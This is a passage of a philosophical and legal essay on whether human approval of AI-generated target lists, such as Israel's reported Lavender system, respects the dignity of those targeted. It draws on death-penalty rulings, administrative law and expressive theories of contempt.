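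Sparrow adds that the chance of attacking someone who has surrendered grows with the number of targets a weapon might strike. The same is true of a list. Suppose 10,000 approved entries stay open for thirty days, and each day one in a thousand of the men listed surrenders or suffers a disabling wound. By the end, nearly 300 entries will be for men who became hors de combat after somebody approved an attack on them. If each approval expired after a day, there would be ten such entries. These rates are invented, but even an approval that was correct when given becomes less reliable with age.

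### Four people who could hold back

Like Walzer's soldiers, a sniper sees the man he is about to kill, perhaps even his face, and almost nothing can change between his decision and the bullet's arrival. He can't take a prisoner at six hundred metres, but he can see raised hands and hold his fire.

A drone crew sees the man in less detail but for much longer. It can see raised hands and children on the screen, and can sometimes steer a missile away after launching it. But the crew needs permission to attack, and once it has permission it may be under pressure to use it. The Uruzgan crew's response to the morning prayers showed that a crew can see a reason to stop without treating it as one.

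A bomber crew with a set of coordinates can refuse to drop the bomb. But one house looks much like another from several kilometres up, so any reason the crew has to refuse this target would apply to every other. A pilot who turns back does so because he has become unwilling to bomb, not to spare Elias in particular.

The officer approving entries is safe and can reject a name with one keystroke, so she risks less by refusing than a soldier in a trench does. She can show mercy of a kind if the file gives her a reason to. She might learn that Elias is nineteen, or that the group forced him to join, and strike him off. But she can't respond to anything that happens later. She can't accept his surrender, because he has not made one when she reviews his entry at two o'clock.

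A way to cancel approvals would help. The hotline could send Elias's name to the target list, and the army could require the operator to check for changes before calling an aircraft. It could also require someone to look at the house just before the attack and give that person the power to call it off. Checking the list protects people who surrender, but only a last look at the house gives anyone a chance to see the trousers and show mercy.

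### Killing people at home

To surrender, a man has to know that he is under attack, or at least that somebody is there to see him. He usually knows this on a battlefield, but not at home in the evening. An army that uses software to track people to their homes, as Israel reportedly has, attacks them when they are least likely to know. A man at home may have no weapon to lay down, and if he is asleep, he can't signal at all.

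The law does not clearly forbid attacking a man who has no chance to surrender. Attackers need not offer an enemy that chance, or every ambush would be a crime, but they may not order that there be no survivors. Sparrow sees two ways to read that ban. It may forbid only deliberately denying any chance to surrender, in which case an army may bomb listed men in their beds, provided that it would accept the surrender of any who managed to make one. Or it may also require armies to protect that chance, in which case a method that leaves thousands of men without it could violate the ban, whatever the commanders intended.

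Melzer went further in his guidance for the ICRC, arguing that attackers should use the least harmful means that will work, even against lawful targets, and so must sometimes capture a man they could have killed. Important states and commentators rejected this. The rule would often not have helped Elias anyway, because sending soldiers into his district to arrest him might kill more people than the bomb.

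Home is also where a fighter looks least like one, because there he takes baths, smokes on the balcony and walks around half-dressed. An army that waits until he is home attacks when an observer would be most likely to see him as a fellow creature, but no observer is present. The army chooses the house because it is easy to find and need not intend this effect, but nobody sees him in the way that mercy depends on.

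### Is the power to say no enough?

The fullest case that human approval meets the demand is *Programmed to Obey*, by the Israeli law professors Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky (2025). They start from the undisputed point that the law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to, and argue that this freedom to hold back is part of human dignity. They say people need to believe that their lives are not predetermined, and a soldier who can say "I will not pull the trigger" sustains that belief on both sides. An army of autonomous weapons, by contrast, could always use all the force the law permits against every lawful target.

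They care about the choice, not the feeling behind it, so a soldier who spares a man on a whim exercises the same freedom as one who pities him. They conclude that the argument doesn't condemn software that only recommends targets. An officer who defers to the software, they reason, does so because she thinks it is better at telling who is a lawful target, but she has not deferred to it on whether to spare one. They add that their test concerns the formal ability to choose. Courts hold soldiers responsible even though they act under heavy pressure from comrades and commanders.

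They are right that the officer can trust a machine about Elias's status and still spare him. She is free to refuse, as they say, but with only his score and photograph, it is hard to see what reason she would have to. Orwell, who was also free to refuse, could see what the soldier he spared was doing.

A purely formal test would also be too easy to pass, because a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon could have chosen not to. Shany and Shereshevsky count only a human's ability to intervene during the engagement and expressly exclude what people do beforehand. On that definition, the officer's approval seven hours earlier does not seem to count. The people whose freedom matters are the operator who gets the alert and the pilot, so an army would be wrong to name the officer as the human who decided.

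Accepting that an officer may spare someone on a whim raises a further problem. If the software deleted one approved name in fifty at random, every man on the list would have the same chance of being spared as he would with an officer who spares one in fifty on impulse, and his future would be just as open. Hardly anyone would call the random deletion respectful. If the officer's impulse is better, it is because an impulse can be a response to the man, which again requires her to know something about him.

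### The case against mercy

Some critics think that none of this would be a loss. Their simplest argument is that mercy is optional, so nobody can complain of not getting it. Elias has no right to be spared, but he can still object to a system in which nobody could spare him. Applicants for a discretionary grant have no right to the money either, yet they could fairly complain if the office threw away every application unopened. He is asking only that someone be able to consider sparing him, and that person may still decide to kill him.

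Soldiers also show mercy unequally. Orwell saw a man "similar to yourself", and soldiers see that likeness more easily in some people than in others. Heller argues that compassion brings bias and negative emotions with it, and that a fair account of human soldiers must include those who show no compassion and murder civilians. This is a serious objection to leaving decisions to soldiers' feelings in general, but it has less force against a reviewer who can only remove names from a list. She can't act on hatred by adding anyone, though she may approve doubtful entries from a group she dislikes. Her mercy may still favour men who remind her of her brother. Checking her refusals and approvals for patterns is a better remedy than abolishing mercy, which would make treatment equal only by killing the men she would have spared.

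Heller's strongest claim is that choosing not to kill a lawful target has unintended consequences that make war less humane overall, most obviously when the spared man goes on to kill. Whether mercy leads to more deaths than it prevents depends on how dangerous the spared men are. Suppose an armed group of 30,000 kills 1,500 people in a year. That is one death for every twenty members, so sparing twenty average members for a year leads to about one death. An army may reasonably value its soldiers and civilians above enemy fighters, but it would have to value them twenty times as highly before sparing an average member did more harm than good. Elias lays mines, which makes him more dangerous than the average member, and an officer's decision to spare him may lead to the deaths of the next people to drive down the supply road.

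That is a good reason to kill Elias, and an officer who weighs it and approves the strike has met the demand. But the reason doesn't show that nobody should weigh it. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh the value of human choice. Judging by the numbers, mercy also seems to do the least harm when it spares the junior members who fill out a long list, and in Gaza these were reportedly the men whose entries got the shortest review.

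The remaining objection is that machines could notice a surrender themselves. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) discusses the criticism that autonomous weapons miss subtle cues of surrender, but still regards them as a step towards less brutal war. Heller thinks the law's distinctions mostly rest on visible signs, and holds that recognising surrender is a matter of recognising objects and behaviour.

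Sparrow thinks recognizing surrender is much harder. Surrendering means intending to stop fighting and signaling this so plainly that an enemy could not reasonably miss it. The signals vary between places and kinds of unit, and some are false. In the 2003 Iraq war, fighters who pretended to surrender killed US Marines in at least two ambushes, and American soldiers became quicker to shoot people who behaved oddly while giving up. A machine that treated every raised hand as a real surrender would be easy to fool.

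Sparrow saw no reason in principle why a machine could not learn all this. His doubts about computer vision date from 2015, and software has since become far better at recognizing what people in a picture are doing. He also considered radio beacons that would announce a surrender to any weapon in range, though he doubted that irregular fighters would carry them. Another of his solutions was to make the weapon ask a human for permission before each attack. He thought this would work, but it would make the weapon slower and unable to fight without communications. The person giving permission would also decide after the weapon had found its target, rather than seven hours earlier.

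The critics have a good case on surrender. Software that compared hotline calls with the target list would have saved Elias, and a camera over his house that could recognise raised hands might have too. Either would have protected him better than the officer's approval did, and neither requires human feeling. An army that cares about the ban on attacking people who surrender has reason to build both.

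Mercy is harder to build in. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that engineers might one day make weapons that imitate human restraint, and that this would weaken their argument, but they see few signs that states plan to do it. Enemy fighters could also exploit such restraint. If software spared every man who was holding up his trousers, fighters would soon learn to hold up theirs to avoid being shot. Orwell's restraint could not be exploited this way, because he was not following a rule that the man on the trench could have counted on.

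## What can death-penalty law teach about deciding on each person individually?

Orwell spared a man for a reason that no rule listed, and firing would have broken no rule. Since 1976 the US Supreme Court has gone further for people convicted of murder, holding that a state may not execute someone unless a judge or jury was free to spare him for reasons particular to him and his crime. This rule applies even when guilt is certain, much as the dignity objection is supposed to apply even when an army kills the right man. The Court's opinions also explain, in more detail than most philosophy does, what it takes to decide about a person rather than a category.

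### Automatic death sentences

According to the prosecution's evidence, James Woodson had been drinking heavily on the day of the robbery, and Luby Waxton hit him and threatened to kill him to make him come along. Woodson sat in the car as a lookout while Waxton and Leonard Tucker went into a shop in North Carolina, where one of them killed the cashier. Tucker pleaded guilty to lesser crimes and went to prison. Woodson refused to plead guilty, saying that Waxton had forced him to take part. A jury convicted him of first-degree murder, and state law made death the only sentence for that crime.

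North Carolina had adopted that law, which took the choice away from juries, in answer to *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), in which the U.S. Supreme Court condemned death sentences from juries that had no standards to guide them. *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) overturned the sentence by five votes to four. Two of the five justices rejected the death penalty in every case. The other three relied on the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments, and wrote that an automatic sentence treats the convicted as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass" and leaves no room for compassion. In their view, respect for humanity requires the sentencer to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime. They confined this requirement to death sentences because death is final, and differs more from life in prison than a hundred years in prison differ from one or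 two.

Approving targets from a list works like North Carolina's law when approval follows automatically from the score. Letting officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale, as the Israeli army reportedly did, is close to sentencing everyone in a category alike. Greater accuracy would not meet the justices' objection, because their reasoning didn't depend on doubt about Woodson's guilt. They had left open whether death could be automatic for an extremely narrow group, such as prisoners already serving life who kill again. A federal district court rejected automatic death sentences even for that group in the case of the Nevada prisoner Shuman, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in 1987.

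The three justices also had evidence that people resist such rules. In Washington, D.C., where first-degree murder still carried an automatic death sentence, juries convicted in only 12 of 60 trials between 1953 and early 1960. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, answered that one juror in twelve can block a conviction, so these refusals are weak evidence of what society thinks. He also pointed out that Georgia could execute a man convicted on identical evidence, merely because its jury could choose the sentence. The sceptic makes the same complaint about Elias, who dies from the same bomb whatever the officer thinks about him.

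Over many cases, though, the choice greatly affected who lived. Juries that could choose generally imposed death on fewer than one in five people convicted of capital murder. The ruling saved Woodson and 120 other prisoners awaiting execution, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Subject of Famous Supreme Court Decision Has Made a New Life*. Woodson left prison in 1993 and later ran the kitchen of a rescue mission.

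### Facts in a person's favour

Sandra Lockett was 21 when, according to the main witness against her, she waited in the car while her friends robbed a pawnshop in Ohio. Nobody had planned to kill the owner, but he grabbed the gun and it went off. The gunman avoided the death penalty by agreeing to testify. Ohio law required a death sentence for Lockett unless the victim had brought on the crime, she had acted under duress or strong provocation, or the crime came mainly from mental illness or deficiency. The judge had reports on her youth, her progress in giving up heroin and her good prospects of rehabilitation. He said he had "no alternative", whether he liked the law or not.

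The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978) overturned Sandra Lockett's death sentence. Four justices stated the rule that the Court has followed since. In all but the rarest cases, the law may not stop the sentencer from considering anything about the defendant's character, record or crime that the defendant offers as a reason for a lesser sentence. The trial judge had a full file on Lockett but was not allowed to act on it. An officer would be in the same position if her orders let her reject an entry only when the software had identified the wrong man. She could read that the group forced Elias to join, but she could not reject his entry for that reason.

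Monty Lee Eddings was sixteen when he shot a highway patrol officer who had stopped his car. Oklahoma let him present any evidence in mitigation, and witnesses described his father's beatings and emotional development several years behind his age. The judge gave weight to his youth but thought that the law barred him from considering the violent childhood. The state's appeals court agreed because Eddings had known right from wrong. In *Eddings v. Oklahoma* (1982), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back. They held that the appeals court had looked only for a legal excuse, and that evidence can be a reason for mercy without excusing anything. A judge may give such evidence little weight but may not refuse to consider it.

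Status-based targeting invites the same mistake. Elias's status as a fighter settles whether the army may kill him, much as knowing right from wrong settled whether Oklahoma could convict Eddings, but it doesn't settle whether the army should. The Oklahoma judge was held back by his own understanding of the law, not by the statute. This matters for Shany and Shereshevsky's view that a formal power to refuse is enough, because under *Eddings* that power is worth little to an officer trained to refuse only when she finds an error.

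The justices added that consistency produced by ignoring individual differences is "a false consistency". B., the Israeli officer who trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier, was right that consistent treatment has some value. But software treats people consistently only in the features it measures, and that would not help the phone dealer who has the same score as Elias.

### Believing that somebody else decides

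Bobby Caldwell killed the owner of a Mississippi grocery shop while robbing it. His lawyers told the jurors that his life was in their hands. The prosecutor called this unfair, because the state's supreme court would automatically review any death sentence, and the judge told the jurors that they ought to know about the review. In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the sentence, ruling that a state may not rest a death sentence on the decision of people it has led to believe that the responsibility lies elsewhere.

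The Court reasoned that responsibility can get lost between the jury and the appeals court. An appeals court works from a written record, never meets the defendant and usually presumes that the jury was right. If each relies on the other, the defendant can be put to death without anyone having decided that he should be. Jurors who wanted to pass the decision on could do so only by choosing death, because the higher court would not review a life sentence. People facing a horrible choice are also glad to be told that it isn't really theirs.

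A chain of approvals has the same weaknesses. The officer may believe that the software and the analysts have already established what Elias is. The operator sees an approval and, like the pilot, assumes that somebody has judged the case. If the officer is in doubt, she can leave the decision to people further along only by approving the entry, because a rejected name goes no further. But those people know less about Elias than she does. These weaknesses do not depend on guilt or punishment, so *Caldwell* applies to war more easily than the other rulings do.

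The rule in *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985) covers only what officials tell jurors, not the excuses jurors invent for themselves. Applied to targeting, it would cover commanders who teach their staff to treat the AI system's target list as settled, but not an officer's own automation bias. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote the majority needed, wrote separately that accurate information about later review would have been acceptable. In *Romano v. Oklahoma* (1994), the Court upheld a death sentence even though the jurors had learned that another jury had already condemned the same man for a different murder.

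Telling an officer that the software is right nine times out of ten is also just information, as an army could argue, provided that the figure is true and she still understands that nobody else will decide about this man. It becomes a problem when she takes the figure to mean that the decision has already been made.

### What a pattern can prove

Warren McCleskey, a Black man, received a death sentence in Georgia for killing a white police officer during a robbery. He challenged it with a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases by David Baldus and two colleagues. People charged with killing white victims had received the death penalty in 11% of cases, and people charged with killing Black victims in 1%. After allowing for 39 other factors, Baldus found that defendants with white victims were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as defendants with Black victims.

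In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that these figures did not prove that race had influenced McCleskey's own sentence. Because criminal justice depends on discretion, the Court demanded "exceptionally clear proof" before inferring that anyone had abused that discretion.

The Court has accepted statistics as proof of discrimination in jury selection and employment, so it didn't hold that group figures never bear on individual cases. Its finding that 2,000 cases couldn't show why one jury chose death therefore doesn't settle whether the phone records of 4,000 residents can show that Elias is a fighter. The Court was deciding who had to prove what. It presumed that the officials had acted properly and required the man facing execution to show otherwise from facts about his own case. An army that attacks everyone who scores above a threshold, unless something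 in the file clears him, puts a similar burden on a man who doesn't know that he is on a list. The law of war, as Melzer reads it, puts the burden on the attacker.

The Baldus figures also count against relying on human judgment. Baldus testified that race mattered most in the middling cases, where jurors had a real choice. Among those, 34% of the cases with white victims ended in a death sentence, compared with 14% of the cases with Black victims. The difference disappeared in the worst cases. The discretion that lets a jury spare someone like Lockett also lets it value some victims above others. An officer's power to reject names would likewise matter most for the doubtful entries, where her sympathies could most easily influence her decision.

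In the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*, its former director Richard Dieter calls the ruling a missed opportunity that blocked claims based on patterns of racial bias. He notes that 78% of the 1,473 executions since the ruling were for murders of white people, although more murder victims in the United States are Black than white. An army that wants its reviewers to use their judgment should act on patterns in their decisions even when no single decision looks wrong, which the Court declined to do.

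### How little can count as consideration

Some later rulings require very little individual consideration. Scott Blystone robbed and killed a hitchhiker in Pennsylvania and chose to offer no mitigating evidence. State law required a death sentence if the jury found an aggravating circumstance and no mitigating one. In *Blystone v. Pennsylvania* (1990), five justices upheld his sentence because the law had allowed the jury to consider any mitigating evidence he might have offered.

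*Jones v. Mississippi* (2021) was about life without parole for a boy who killed his grandfather at fifteen, but the Court drew on its death-penalty cases. It held, six to three, that the judge's discretion to choose a lighter sentence was enough. The judge did not have to find that the boy was beyond reform or explain how he had weighed the boy's age.

By that standard, a defendant has received individual consideration if the sentencer was allowed to consider him individually. The officer who spent twenty seconds on Elias was allowed to reject him, so a defender of the human-approval claim can say that she met the standard too. If the standard is tolerable in court, it is because of the procedures around it. Blystone's jurors had already heard the evidence against him and found him guilty beyond a reasonable doubt. His lawyers could have called witnesses, but he decided against it. Even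 when a jury has nothing to weigh on the defendant's side, somebody had the job of looking for it, whereas Elias's entry is empty because nobody looked.

To give a man on the target list the protections that the stricter death-penalty rulings give a defendant, the army would have to change both the officer's screen and her orders. His entry would give the reasons to think he fights for the group. Someone other than the person or program that nominated him would first search for facts against killing him, such as a clerical job, signs that he had left the group, or a realistic chance of arresting him. Her orders would let her reject him for any such reason, or out of mercy, and would tell her that nobody after her will ask whether he should die. She would also record her reason so that another person could check it. If the search and her review each took an hour, a list of 37,000 names would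 occupy a hundred people for about three months. Few armies at war would accept that without a good argument that courts are the right model.

### Punishment and war

The obvious argument against the model is that a court decides what a convicted person deserves, while an army decides whether someone belongs to the enemy's forces or poses a danger. Threats, drink and a violent childhood matter in court because they can reduce a person's blame, but a violent childhood doesn't make an enemy soldier less dangerous. Much of the evidence that *Lockett* and *Eddings* let in, such as how Eddings's father treated him, therefore has no bearing on whether an army may kill someone.

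American courts do sometimes ask about danger, though. Texas required jurors to decide whether a defendant would probably commit more violence. In Lockett's case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that it had upheld this law because Texas judges let defendants respond with any mitigating circumstances they could show. So a judgment about threat can be individual too. For Elias, the relevant facts would be whether he still lays mines, whether he wants to stop, and whether the army could stop him without killing him.

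A deeper difference is that a condemned prisoner is already in custody, so the state loses little by taking years to decide. Once an army has captured a fighter, the law of war likewise allows it to execute him only after a proper trial. Before capture, telling him about a hearing would warn him to run, and people driving along the supply road may die because of the delay. Any duty to consider Elias as an individual must therefore be one that the army can carry out in hours and without his help.

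Samuel Issacharoff and Richard Pildes, law professors at New York University, argue in *Targeted Warfare* (2013) that decisions in war have nevertheless become more like those of a court. Uniforms made it obvious who belonged to an army, and membership was reason enough to kill or detain someone. Against enemies who wear no uniform, they argue, a state increasingly has to justify force by what a particular person has done or the role he plays. Officials then have to make something like a court's findings about him, and armies need procedures for doing this well. Issacharoff and Pildes mean this partly as a claim about what people now accept as legitimate, which can change before the law does.

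Detention law supports them best. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court held that an American citizen detained as an enemy fighter has a right to learn the basis for his detention and to get a fair chance to contest it before a neutral decision-maker. The record on killing is mixed. A president reading suspects' biographies fits their account, while signature strikes do not. Lavender reportedly fits it only on the surface, because the system marked men one at a time but officers no longer had to find out why, so the army could identify thousands of men without judging any of them individually.

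Their argument is still a good answer to an army that defends itself by pointing to uniformed soldiers, who can be identified by their clothes. An army that infers a man's role from his calls and journeys is making a finding about him, and it can't excuse carelessness by citing cases where no finding was needed. But the comparison with death-penalty law is risky, because calling a strike a judgment may give it a court's authority without any of a court's safeguards.

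### A duty to keep deciding

Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, international lawyers at Tel Aviv University, avoid the question of guilt by turning to administrative law, which governs officials who grant licences and benefits. An official with the power to decide case by case may not bind herself to a rule that allows no exceptions. In *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016), they argue that a state at war has this kind of power over the people it attacks, including enemies, and owes it to them to exercise real discretion. They think an autonomous weapon breaks this duty because its makers fixed its responses beforehand, so nobody considers whether the person it targets is an exception.

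Few states would agree that they owe enemy fighters what they owe applicants for a licence, and using mines would also violate a strict version of the duty. But the idea suits list-based approval well, because it explains how a human can fail in the same way as a machine. An officer who approves everyone with a score above 80 is following a fixed rule instead of judging each person.

English law has a moderate version of the requirement to consider each person individually. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), Lord Reid held that an authority may adopt a general policy if it is always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An army could use a threshold on the same condition. Elias had something new to say when he called the hotline at eight o'clock, and the army failed him because the woman who listened could not reach anyone with power over the list.

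### AI in the courtroom

Judges now use software that scores people, and philosophers have asked what defendants lose by it. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that a judge who leaves sentencing to an AI system fails the defendant even if the system chooses exactly the sentence an expert would have chosen. She relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's notion of recognition respect, which we owe to people simply because they are moral agents. On her account, somebody has to endorse the judgment for this particular person, knowing what it will do to his life, and a judge who only reports the system's output has not done that. The jurors in Caldwell's case heard that a higher court would carry the responsibility, and Susienka worries about people who shift responsibility to a machine in the same way.

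Susienka doubts that a human signature repairs the loss. COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, was meant to be one tool among several, but she writes that courts have often relied on it alone. A judge who can overrule a program is under pressure not to. She quotes a study for the Council of Europe by Karen Yeung, who warns that people in this position become "moral crumple zones" who take the blame for a system they only partly control. An army that names the approving officer after a bad strike may be using that officer the same way.

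She goes too far in saying that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. Elias's score is some evidence that he is a fighter, even if it is much weaker than it looks. She has a stronger argument that a person deserves a judgment about his own case, not merely a report about people who resemble him. She also accepts that someone who has suffered from biased judges may reasonably prefer a machine, and the Baldus figures make that preference easy to understand.

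Susienka distinguishes decisions about weapons from sentencing for two reasons. Soldiers often act in haste and under strong emotion, and a judge's role gives her duties to the defendant. An officer who works through a list at two in the afternoon, seven hours before anyone drops a bomb, is not acting in haste. But she doesn't have a judge's duties, so Elias can expect less from her. She owes him no hearing and need not consider how his father treated him. Recognition respect, as Darwall describes it, does not depend on anybody's role, however. If Susienka is right that it requires someone to endorse a grave decision about this particular person, then a man picked out by name has that claim on whoever decides to kill him, provided she has time to meet it. The claim is weaker for soldiers under fire, who may have no time to consider anyone individually.

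## What does mass algorithmic targeting say about the people subjected to it?

An officer who picks out a man by name may owe him a judgment about his own case. But scoring software also rates people no officer will ever look at, including most of Elias's neighbours. If they have a complaint, it is about what the whole practice implies about people like them, and it falls under the demand that killing must not express contempt for a person or for the population he comes from.

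### How an act can express contempt

Some philosophers think an act can wrong people through the attitude it expresses, apart from any damage it does. Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes give a general account of this idea in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000). They hold that having an attitude towards someone means being disposed to notice certain things about him and to treat certain facts as reasons. A man who stays away from his sick mother to avoid infecting her does the same thing as a man who stays away to spare himself unpleasantness, but the second man's act expresses callousness because his reason is callous.

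Another of their examples separates the attitude from the damage. If your neighbours casually toss beer bottles onto your lawn, you have a mess to pick up, and you have also suffered an "expressive harm" because they disregarded you. If the wind had blown the same bottles there, you would have only the mess.

For Anderson and Pildes, the right interpretation of what an act expresses is the one that best fits a community's other practices and its history, and people must be able to recognise it if they examine themselves honestly. An act can express something the person did not intend. Anderson and Pildes imagine a white hotel guest who hands his car keys to a Black man in a business suit, assuming that he parks the cars. The guest means no offence, but he has insulted the man. Feeling insulted does not settle what an act expresses, and neither does majority opinion. American men routinely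 complimented female colleagues on their looks before most people saw that this treated the women as decoration.

Groups can express attitudes that none of their members hold. Legislators who feel no contempt for Black people can still pass a contemptuous law to win the votes of people who do. Similarly, an army can express contempt for a district through its rules even if every officer privately pities the people who live there. Recognition is harder for an army to achieve, since someone has to know something about the person targeted, whereas contempt can be found by looking at which facts the rules require staff to count as reasons and which to ignore.

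### Scoring nearly everyone

Lavender reportedly rated most of Gaza's residents. Scoring people on this scale treats living in a territory as reason enough to assess someone as a possible target. That isn't necessarily contemptuous. Airport staff scan every passenger as a possible bomber, and few passengers feel insulted, because the scan protects them and applies to everyone. But an army that scores an enemy population exempts its own, and the scoring makes residents safer only if a low score protects them.

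Whether scoring people shows concern for them depends on how the scores are used. If staff call off strikes on houses full of people with low scores, the policy shows some concern for the residents. If the software only adds names to the target list, a low score protects someone only until the threshold drops. According to one Israeli officer, the army lowered the threshold on days when it was short of targets, which would mean a resident's safety depended partly on how many other targets the army had.

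A human signature can't change what the scoring means, because the officer sees only the entries that reached the threshold and nobody approves the scoring of everyone else.

Article 36, the British campaign group, bases its case largely on this stage. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, warn of "systematic social labelling for the purposes of violence". They argue that people have a right to keep their personal data out of such systems, and they want states to stop using AI-driven target recommendations until there are rules for them. Unlike most arguments about dignity in war, this complaint covers people whom no one will ever attack. But it is hard to apply as a right against an army, because Elias would have the most reason to opt out. It makes more sense as a duty on the companies that hold the data, which Guyot and Moyes also propose. A phone company could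 refuse to let an army use its customers' records for targeting, and it wouldn't need to know which customers are fighters.

### Accepting a known error rate

All armies make mistakes, and so do surgeons. A hospital does not show contempt for patients by performing an operation that it knows kills some of them, since they stand to benefit and the staff try to reduce the deaths. Civilians on a target list get no benefit, so whether the army shows them contempt depends largely on whether it tries to reduce its errors when it easily could.

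Lavender reportedly listed 37,000 people, 10% of them wrongly. Suppose a three-minute check of each name against independent sources would clear 80% of the people wrongly listed and mistakenly clear 5% of the fighters. Checking the whole list would take 1,850 hours and remove 2,960 wrongly listed people, or about 38 minutes of work for each. It would also remove about 1,665 fighters. An army that weighed these figures and decided against the check would at least have taken those 2,960 people into account, while an army that never considered a check would be closer to the neighbours with the beer bottles.

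People measure the program's errors and decide how to respond to them. If the Israeli officers' account is right, the army treated the finding that one entry in ten was wrong as a reason to stop checking names, when it could have checked every one. In that case, the army's choice shows more about how much it valued the people wrongly listed than the software's error rate does.

Unequal care would be further evidence. Anderson and Pildes mention white rescue workers who resuscitate white disaster victims first. Suppose some aid workers from the army's own country live in Elias's district, and staff spend an hour on each of their entries and twenty seconds on everyone else's. A state may owe more to its own citizens, but that would hardly justify so large a difference.

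The officer who approves a name under such a policy acts on the army's behalf, so her own feelings do not change what the policy expresses. Her approval changes that only if it gives the army a real chance to find out that it is wrong about someone.

### A fixed number of civilian deaths

The third feature is the reported limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a junior suspect, which the Israeli military denies having applied as the officers describe. The law requires an attacker to weigh the civilian deaths expected from a strike against the military advantage and to take feasible precautions to reduce them, so every additional expected death counts against the strike. If the phone dealer's children live upstairs from Elias and leave for school at eight, the officer has a reason to wait until then.

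A flat limit of 15 removes that reason. Staff who apply it mechanically treat a strike that will kill nobody else as no more acceptable than one that will kill fifteen other people, and refuse one that will kill sixteen. In Anderson and Pildes's terms, the rule requires them to ignore the first fifteen deaths. Of the three features, this one expresses contempt most clearly. A limit could instead be a ceiling that officers need higher approval to exceed, while they still have to keep deaths as low as they can.

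A clerk with a pencil could apply a tariff of this kind without any software. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces the habit of reducing targeting to numbers back to the Vietnam War, and argues that relying too much on computer models may make civilian harm seem normal. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, goes further and blames the law's own balancing test, arguing that weighing lives against military advantage makes people "expendable and even replaceable". That seems too strong, because weighing a death means treating it as a reason against the attack, even if only a weak one.

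An officer who checks the expected civilian deaths in a household against the permitted number adds little by approving the strike. A commander has already decided how much the family's deaths matter, and the officer would change the meaning of the strike only if she weighed those deaths again herself.

### Does the software add contempt of its own?

People chose whom to score, what to do about the errors and how many deaths to allow, but Elke Schwarz thinks the technology itself also helps devalue human life. She wrote *Devalued Humanity* (2024) about Gaza five months into the war, drawing on the philosopher Günther Anders, who asked what had made the monstrous crimes of the Nazi period possible. Anders answered that people in industrial societies can produce far more than they can imagine, so they attend to the process, lose sight of its results and stop feeling responsible. He also described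 a "Promethean shame", in which people compare themselves with their flawless machines and feel inferior. Schwarz infers that human life loses value in general, though some populations suffer the consequences far more than others.

Her argument about targeting is more direct. She writes that AI systems can only "see" people as objects, so a system dehumanizes someone as soon as it identifies him as a target. But in the same passage she adopts the philosopher David Livingstone Smith's definition of dehumanization as an attitude, a way of thinking about others that precedes the violence. A program has no such attitude. It processes a person as data, but so does a hospital scanner, without degrading the patient. On Smith's definition, we have to look for dehumanization in the people who built the system, adopted it or got used to it.

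In *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, a paper for Article 36, Dawes (2022) argues that atrocities generally come from systems rather than cruel personalities. Software belongs to those systems, he argues, and absorbs the prejudices of the people around it even when it works as intended. During the Iraq war, the Pentagon had a program for estimating civilian harm called "Bugsplat". Its purpose was to limit civilian deaths, and its calculations would have been the same under any other name, so the contempt was in the name people gave it.

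Software can still make a contemptuous policy more likely and spread it further. Vestner points out that using AI in targeting requires people to turn qualitative judgments into quantitative ones. A program can't apply the word "excessive", so somebody has to enter a number, which the program then applies to thousands of strikes. Dawes adds that restraint tends to give way in small steps, each making the next seem tolerable. A number on a settings page is easy to change this way.

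Human approval is therefore a poor answer to this part of the dignity objection. A landslide can kill a whole village without contempt, because contempt requires someone with an attitude towards the victims. If an army's rules treat a population as if it counted for little, pointing out that humans made the decisions strengthens the objection.

An officer's signature shows respect for the person targeted when the officer has examined the case, because it shows that the army would not leave a death to a machine. An approval given after a glance at a photograph is closer to a formality, and it can also mislead outsiders. Buzatu writes in *Bombing Clouds* that AI-assisted targeting in the Iran campaign may have obscured how officials made decisions while humans remained formally in the loop.

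### Respect through precision

Armies have often shown contempt for enemy populations by shelling their towns, with no software involved. An army that tries to work out who the fighters are seems to show more respect. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) reports that supporters of these systems expect more accurate operations that comply better with the law. Anderson and Pildes would take this expectation seriously, because they think we show respect for people largely by seeking results that are good for them. If scoring software replaced the bombardment of Elias's district and fewer of his neighbours died, the new policy would express more regard for them than the old one.

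The argument fails where the software adds attacks, as Lavender reportedly did, instead of replacing cruder ones. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) calls the present an era of "mass precision", in which armies attack faster and on a larger scale while promising accuracy.

Careful selection also benefits only the people it covers. With a limit of fifteen civilian deaths for one junior suspect, up to fifteen of every sixteen people killed could be people nobody selected. The care the army took in selecting the sixteenth shows no respect for the other fifteen.

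### Who decides what a practice means?

A sceptic may say that contempt is in the eye of the beholder. The legal theorist Matthew Adler (2000), in *Expressive Theories of Law*, which shares its main title with Anderson and Pildes's article, criticized theories that judge laws by their meaning. His criticism was mostly about linguistic meaning. Anderson and Pildes replied that they had something else in mind, and Adler agreed that the two sides had "failed to join issue".

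The harder problem is that their account relies on a community with shared practices, and on courts to settle disputes about what the state's acts express. Two populations at war share few conventions and no such court. One side may see the scoring of a territory's whole population as an effort to spare civilians, and the other may see it as an insult to that population.

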